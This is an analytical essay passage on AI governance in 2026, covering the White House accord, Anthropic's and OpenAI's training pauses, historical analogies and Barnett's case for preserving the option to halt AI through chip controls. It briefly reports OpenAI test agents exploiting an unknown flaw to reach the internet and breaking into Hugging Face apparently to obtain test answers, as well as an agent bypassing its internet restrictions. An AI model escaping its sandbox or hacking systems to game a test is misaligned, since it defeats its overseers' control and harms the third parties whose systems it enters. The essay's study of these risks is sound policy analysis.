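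The staff letter was not the only reason for the talks, either. The organisers of the red-lines campaign say Trump and Xi had discussed the need for guardrails at a summit earlier that year. Worries about catastrophe do seem to have made the subject more urgent by September, when the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said these worries had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda.

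On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's now-preferred name for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the safeguards, bring in an outside evaluator and make a board committee responsible. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method. The accord is voluntary, though IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it leaves open turning the promises into law.

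At the signing, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there probably wouldn't be a second place. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up Trump's terms as telling the companies to press ahead, be optimistic and police themselves.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model better from theft and make it behave more reliably. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

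Anthropic's delay in training its latest model is less substantial given the company's pace. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company had stopped all such progress for six weeks, its average speed over the year would still have been nearly 1.8 times the old one. But it continued smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

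Companies also kept releasing new models. Anthropic released two on 9 November, and *AI #196*, the Thanksgiving issue of Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, discusses new ones from OpenAI and Google.

Amodei wants a law because a single company that ignores voluntary rules could endanger everyone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that under his proposal, regulators could block the training or release of a model if its safety hadn't kept up with its abilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait.

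OpenAI made its own proposal a few hours later. It wants limits on how much more intelligent than people AI can become, and companies could raise these limits as their safeguards improve. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI doesn't say what the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI also proposes to measure intelligence mainly by how well a model predicts text, which its chief scientist admits is difficult to compare between companies.

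### Did petitions or incidents cause the pauses?

Campaigners had been asking for a pause since 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic acted only after AI agents had started breaking into outside systems, which suggests that these incidents prompted them to act. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models that it had made less likely to refuse requests. According to The Decoder, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently because it might have the answers to the test.

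OpenAI's September pause had a more immediate trigger than the campaigns. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, a Press Trust of India report, says that an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Either reason could have led OpenAI to pause without any petitions.

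Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He doesn't mention the staff letter as a reason, although he links to it and borrows its title. His signing of the letter, more than six weeks before his September essay, is better evidence of what he already believed than of what persuaded him.

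The letter doesn't seem to be just a reaction to the attack, either. It came out about a week after OpenAI disclosed what its models had done, which is very little time to draft a statement and collect over 1,000 signatures at rival companies. It is about automated AI research and doesn't mention escaped agents. The attack probably made people more willing to sign the letter and journalists more willing to cover it.

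In the White House accord, the companies promise to stop their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this promise to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The accord's use of outside evaluators resembles what Amodei proposed 17 days earlier, and researchers had been asking for independent audits for years. But the accord doesn't limit the pace of development, which was the staff letter's only subject.

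Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. Amodei says no incident caused it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where it said it needed to protect the model from theft. The staff letter had asked for time to improve security, but Anthropic's security team could have asked for the same.

Earlier campaigns may still have prepared companies for the incidents. When the agents broke out, companies already had written safety thresholds, and METR had people who could study what happened. This fits Haas's claim that leaders turn to experts after a shock. Without that preparation, OpenAI might have repaired its test environment and carried on.

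Internal records would be the best evidence of whether the petitions influenced OpenAI's decision to pause. If managers discussed only the escaped agents beforehand, the petitions probably had little effect. If they worried about losing staff who had signed the letter, or took their plan from an earlier campaign, the petitions mattered more. Researchers could also compare companies. A pause without an incident at a company where many employees had signed would be evidence for the letter's influence, while a pause after an incident at a company where hardly anyone had signed would be evidence against it. With so few leading companies, the comparison could only be suggestive.

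For now, it seems most likely that incidents determined when OpenAI paused and that campaigners influenced the language of the debate and some of the proposals. Incidents, campaigning or something else may have caused Anthropic's delay.

### Who benefits from a slowdown?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI researchers objected early on that the pause letter concentrated on imagined future dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about future dangers distract people from present ones, in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation.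 This is reassuring about the public, but legislators have limited time and could still neglect one problem for the other.

Later campaigns have paid more attention to how people use AI now. The red-lines organisers' examples include social scoring and chatbots that pretend to be human. They also mention a letter from early 2026 in which over a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the US military use their AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

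Other critics think safety rules would mainly protect the companies proposing them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules written for its own benefit. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside evaluators would come from a small movement with financial and personal ties to the company. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of its article, adds that a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October. An Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the bill's language on federal law overriding state laws.

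The same article quotes a reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who says companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private. He thinks businesses have less power over the rules now that AI is a prominent political issue. Amodei also says federal law should let states adopt stricter rules, and that his proposals should apply only to companies at or near the front of the field. But he hasn't said exactly where that line should be, which matters a lot to a growing competitor.

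Slowing down could be profitable for the leading companies too. UA.News cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who points out that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so investors might welcome a less expensive race. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that same day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

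A proposal can serve a company's interests and still be good, as DuPont's support for limits on CFCs showed. But a company's self-interest is a good reason for governments to choose the evaluators and check their ties to the companies.

### Too much caution, or too little?

Some people, including Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, see no need to slow down. Huang has a financial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need. Trump objects that China might win. This objection is the most serious, because a slowdown that handed the lead to a less careful developer could make AI more dangerous.

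ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. Chinese companies train their models partly on the answers of American models, for example, and copy methods that American companies have shown to work. If American companies waited longer before releasing models, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might stay the same or grow. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it.

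These estimates weaken the objection but don't refute it. Chinese companies might put more effort into their own research if they had less to copy, and spies could still steal models that American companies hadn't released. Delaying releases also wouldn't slow AI development inside American companies, which is what worries the people who signed the staff letter.

Others think the companies have offered far too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company's own race towards superintelligence encourages others to race too. One reader of StanislavKrym's post replied that Anthropic is moving many researchers to safety work as well as delaying a model. UA.News reports that dozens of technical staff have already moved and that more than 100 others will follow.

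A joint slowdown would achieve more, but companies may need the government's help to arrange one. If competitors agree to develop their products more slowly, a court could treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News, and in November three lawyers published *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). The legal risk supports the staff's decision to appeal to the government in their letter, even though some signatories would prefer companies to start on their own.

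A more basic problem with Anthropic's delay, according to Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can tell when its safety work is good enough. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check both, but the public would learn their findings only if the company let them publish.

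## Is AI harder to steer than earlier technologies?

Governments would probably find AI harder to stop than nuclear power or CFCs, because a finished model is easy to copy and many people gain from using it. But training the most capable models still takes huge data centres full of chips that only a few factories can make, which gives governments some control over who develops them. Governments can also influence how hospitals, schools and companies use AI, and some of their methods work much faster than a new school curriculum.

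### How AI differs from the earlier cases

| Feature | Nuclear power | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years to build each plant | Decades of use before the treaty | Federal guidelines two years after the scientists' letter | New models every few months |
| Owners | Utilities and governments | Chemical companies | Mostly laboratories with public grants | A few leading companies, plus anyone who downloads a model |
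| Who gains | Utilities and their customers | Makers and buyers, though some makers gained from substitutes | Researchers, later companies | Developers, employers and individual users |
| Visibility | Hard to hide | Factories, and traces in the air | Ordinary laboratories | Data centres for training, a few chips for use |
| Copying | Slow and expensive | Easy for a chemical company | Easy for a trained biologist | Easy for anyone who has the files |
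| State rivalry | Weak for power stations | Mainly commercial | A secret Soviet weapons programme | Strong, between the United States and China |
| How harm arises | Mainly rare accidents | In proportion to the amount released | Feared from a single escape | From widespread use, and possibly from one system |

A technology is easier to hold back when its potential users would gain little from it. A country that paid for geoengineering would receive only a small part of the benefit. But a company that releases a better AI model can charge for it the same month, and an office worker who uses it to draft a report may save an afternoon. Restricting AI would mean acting against the interests of both.

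AI is much easier to detect while a company is training it than afterwards. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which are about as hard to hide as a nuclear plant. A finished model is a set of files. For the largest open models, the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

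Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the models. The developers can't take a model back if it turns out to be dangerous, which makes a ban very hard to enforce. But open weights can help with other kinds of steering. Academics can study an open model without its maker's permission, and a school system that uses one is less dependent on a single supplier.

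The difference in the last row of the table affects how much harm a partial success prevents. CFCs did damage roughly in proportion to the amount released, so a treaty that eliminated 90% of them would have prevented most of the harm. Some of AI's harms are similar. If half as many pupils have a chatbot write their essays, the total damage to learning should fall by roughly half. But if a single model could cause a catastrophe, removing nine models out of ten might not prevent one.

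A slowdown could reduce the risk of catastrophe even if one AI developer continues. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 40%, compared with 5% if only one developer remains. This assumes that the remaining developer is no more reckless than the others. The usual worry is that only careful companies would join a slowdown, leaving the more reckless ones to continue.

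### The trouble with waiting for school leavers

Schools change the workforce slowly. If people work for 45 years, school leavers and graduates renew about 2.2% of the workforce each year. If a new curriculum takes three years to produce its first graduates, the share of workers who have followed it after *t* years is:

share = (t − 3) / 45

A new curriculum reaches about 16% of the workforce after ten years and takes more than 25 years to reach half. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. A country that began writing an AI curriculum in 2023 would have had its first graduates around the time ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users.

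The electorate changes even more slowly. If people can vote for about 60 years, the same curriculum would reach 12% of voters after ten years. That is a problem for anyone who hopes schools will create a public able to demand better AI policy.

The calculation may slightly understate the effect of schools, because pupils use AI long before they start work and lessons might affect them immediately. But it also assumes that everyone who takes the course benefits from it. If the course changed how one in five of the workers who took it used AI, it would have affected only about 3% of the workforce after ten years. The delay also matters more when technology advances quickly, because in Nelson and Phelps's model faster advances widen the gap between the technology people use and what they could be using.

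### Which public measures act faster?

Adult training reaches people who already have jobs. Suppose a government takes a year to set up a programme and then trains a tenth of the workforce annually:

| Years since the start | Workers reached by a new curriculum | Workers reached by adult training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 4% | 40% |
| 10 | 16% | 90% |
| 20 | 38% | Nearly all |

The programme would be expensive, and workers might need to repeat it every few years as AI changed. There is little evidence yet that short courses have lasting effects. Governments could reduce the cost by starting with people whose mistakes do the most damage, such as benefits officers and doctors.

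Public institutions can use purchasing to steer AI whenever a contract comes up for renewal. Estonia's agreement with OpenAI ends in February 2027, and it can then ask for a different kind of AI tutor without passing a law. Buyers can also specify the default settings, which may matter more than training people to use the tools. *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an example from ChatGPT. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Their use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically.

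A school system could similarly require its chatbot to give hints before answers, but students could still switch to another chatbot, as students in Estonia do.

Professional rules apply to everyone in an occupation at once. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all discourage doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The small increase doesn't prove that the rules held doctors back, since many may not have needed a second opinion. But a medical regulator could change what doctors may do with AI much faster than medical schools could train a new generation.

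Licensing can go further, because a regulator can keep an unlicensed product off the market. Passing the law is usually the slow part. Even California's modest transparency law came a year after the governor vetoed a stronger bill. Licensing also works best when there is a company to hold the licence, and it would do little about a model that someone had already downloaded.

### Has AI spread as fast as it seems?

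Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that society still has time to steer AI. They call AI a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, but don't mean that its effects will be small or predictable. In his World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes four stages from invention to full effect: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early adopters try them, and people and organisations adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, so he expects the transformation to take decades.

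On this view, AI's benefits and harms mostly arise when people deploy it, so managers, professional bodies and legislators have many opportunities to influence it even if the models improve very quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also insist that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens quotes an estimate from their original essay that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

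Evidence from 2026 supports part of this. Nearly all the Estonian teachers surveyed that spring used AI at work, but fewer than a third had changed how they assessed students.

The number of individual users fits their account less well. They dismissed a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, arguing that it captured only curious early adopters, and noted that growth had then slowed. But 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week by September 2026, so the slowdown was temporary. A weekly user may ask for only one recipe, but many habits begin that way. The organisations that are slow to adapt also employ people who already use AI on their own.

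Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) apply the same reasoning to programming, where few regulations slow adoption. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, they argue that AI speeds up the middle of a job, carrying out the work, but does much less to help people decide what to do or deliver the result. They say there is enough evidence to reject the idea that companies will make massive layoffs once AI reaches a certain level of ability. But employment is a poor measure of adoption. The magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet has hired 55% more radiologists since Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them.

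*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but reasonably objects that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. A slow start gives institutions more time, but they can't judge from it how powerful the technology will eventually become.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. A year later, Amodei said that AI was advancing faster mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that keeping AI under control didn't seem particularly hard, which is harder to believe after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Neither development shows that organisations will adopt AI faster, so their economic argument holds up better than their safety argument.

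### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Some organisations have abandoned AI systems they were building or already using. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reports a search of 2,109 entries in a public database of AI controversies, which found 91 cases in which somebody had abandoned a system. Chappidi and Singh also asked 28 people who work on AI about projects their organisations had abandoned or should have abandoned.

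The reasons differed greatly between the two sources. Ethical concerns, most often about bias or privacy, contributed to 81 of the 91 cases in the database. Criticism from users, campaigners or journalists played a part in about half, and legal concerns in about two-fifths. The survey produced 17 cases, including five where the organisation had carried on despite the respondent's doubts. Technical and other development problems were a factor in 14 of the 17, and a lack of resources in nine. Only three involved ethical concerns, and one involved legal concerns.

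This is largely because the database collects scandals. In 85% of its cases, the organisation had already deployed the system, so outsiders could see what it did. Newspapers rarely report on a model that a company dropped because it couldn't get enough data. The survey captures such projects better, but it is very small and its respondents volunteered.

Together, the two sources suggest that outsiders can get a harmful system withdrawn, but usually only after somebody has used it. Before then, organisations mostly ask whether the system works and what it costs. At that stage, a public body could influence these judgments by refusing to buy a system without evidence that it works, or by making its developer pay for the harm it causes.

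Abandoned projects are good evidence that people can choose which AI systems to build and use, but weak evidence that they can prevent a capability from being developed anywhere. None of these cases shows that a society has given up a type of AI. One organisation in the survey stopped developing its own large language model, for example, but it could still buy one.

### How governments could lose the option to stop

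*The Closing Window* asks whether governments could still halt advanced AI if they later decided that it was too dangerous. Barnett has also written about the technical requirements for a halt, so he is hardly neutral, but his argument doesn't require governments to want one now. It has six steps:

1. Some future models may be catastrophically dangerous. He includes models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either.
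2. Once a developer has trained such a model, containing it will be very difficult. It could run on a few chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.
3. Governments should therefore control training. They would ban training above a certain amount of computation, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and inspect one another.
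4. This system would depend on conditions that may not last. Chips might spread too widely to find, for example, or researchers might learn to train dangerous models with much less computation.
5. Some of these changes would be almost impossible to reverse, and nobody can tell beforehand which one will be the point of no return.
6. Governments should therefore protect the option now. They should track chips and AI capabilities, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor how people use chips, and start building trust with rivals.

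Barnett identifies 15 ways to lose the option and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Somebody defeats the monitoring | Existing chips spread too widely; governments lose track of new ones | |
| Limits on training | | Developers train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Methods become more efficient; a new approach needs far less computation |
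| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; its weights get out; one starts to spread by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; rivalry worsens or more countries become important | |

The political failures are generally easier to reverse than the technical ones, so the danger is that governments will change their minds too late to act.

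More efficient methods could make a limit on training ineffective even if everyone obeyed it. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today. At the slower rate, 100 chips would be enough in a little over six years, and at the faster rate in about 20 months. A government that can find a data centre with 100,000 chips could easily miss an office with 100.

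To slow this down, governments would also have to restrict some AI research. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly about their work, which would be intrusive and might drive some of them abroad. He thinks it could help that few people can currently make major advances, because a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project unnoticed.

His list shows how the option could disappear but not how likely that is. A government also can't decide when to act from the lack of a visible point of no return, since people could have said the same five years ago and could say it again in five years. That lack is a good reason to take precautions that impose little burden, but a weaker reason for more burdensome ones.

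Barnett describes the cost of his proposals as relatively small, which is plausible for sharing information about large data centres. His idea of limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips could have larger drawbacks. He would have these buyers rent computing power from large companies, which would make chips easier to track but would also make universities more dependent on the industry that some people want them to criticise.

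Barnett says that his plan would let people keep using existing models because they aren't catastrophically dangerous. That would make a halt much less costly. But his definition of dangerous models includes those that substantially help to develop other dangerous models. If Amodei is right about how much AI already contributes to building its successors, either today's models are close to meeting that definition or the definition is too broad to be useful.

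### One chokepoint or many defences?

Barnett would preserve one powerful means of control. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that preventing the spread of AI is a brittle strategy because it depends on a single chokepoint. They would rather prepare society to withstand misuse, for instance by making computers harder to hack and hospitals better able to handle an outbreak.

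Barnett's 15 ways to lose control are fairly good evidence for their claim. He would probably reply that a government should strengthen a chokepoint before giving it up, especially if no defence would work against the worst attacks. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether defences can improve as fast as the models do. Neither *The Closing Window* nor the published case for resilience shows whether they can.

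A government can improve its defences and track chips without choosing between them yet. Better defences would be useful even if chip controls worked, and knowing where the chips are would be useful if the defences failed. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that governments that neglect resilience may have to impose more burdensome controls later. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, has introduced an essay arguing that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support "radical efforts to preserve optionality". This resembles Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct, though he would also have asked about the drawbacks of each option.

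### What can comparisons with the past prove?

Advocates of almost any AI policy can cite a past technology to support it. Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND. He looks at whether each posed serious risks, had both civilian and military uses, was expensive to develop, and depended on physical things that governments could control.

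Nuclear technology had all four features. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up. Governments concentrated on controlling uranium, plutonium, tests and missiles, because they couldn't make knowledge secret again once it had spread.

Encryption was much harder to control. The American government restricted its export for fear that enemies would use it to hide their communications. But encryption spread anyway because it is largely mathematics and software, and free-speech law made it doubtful that the government could stop people from publishing it. Vermeer therefore warns against any AI policy that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights. This supports Barnett's emphasis on chips, at least while dangerous models need specialized ones.

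Vermeer suggests that rules like those for nuclear technology might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, he prefers the approach that biologists took, with trusted public bodies helping researchers agree on rules. Today's AI seems to fit both descriptions. Training a leading model resembles the nuclear case, while running or modifying an open one is closer to encryption or genetic engineering. As training gets cheaper, more AI will fit the second description.

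Vermeer's comparison of four technologies can't show which feature matters most, because four yes-or-no features can occur in 16 combinations. He chose the technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, so they also aren't a representative sample.

Some of his classifications are also debatable. He says genetic engineering had no dual use, explaining that this describes biotechnology policy at the time of the Asilomar conference. But that leaves out the secret Soviet weapons programme. If he had classified it as dual-use, genetic engineering would look less like a case that researchers could manage through shared norms.

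*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ. People can use them to borrow concepts such as deterrence, caution against policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The differences can also be informative. For instance, controlling AI chips is similar to controlling uranium, but chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect, and nothing in nuclear history is quite like publishing a model's weights.

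This is a sensible defence of using analogies to generate ideas, but it doesn't show that the ideas will work. Hatz included only works that used the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, which would tend to leave out people who had studied the comparison and found no useful lessons in it. She also notes that there has been only one nuclear age, with no counterfactual to compare it to.

Vermeer wrote in 2024 that a moratorium on AI would probably fail without agreement about the risks, but that an alarming incident might change this. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed such incidents, but governments still didn't agree on a moratorium. This fits what he wrote, though he had allowed for either outcome.
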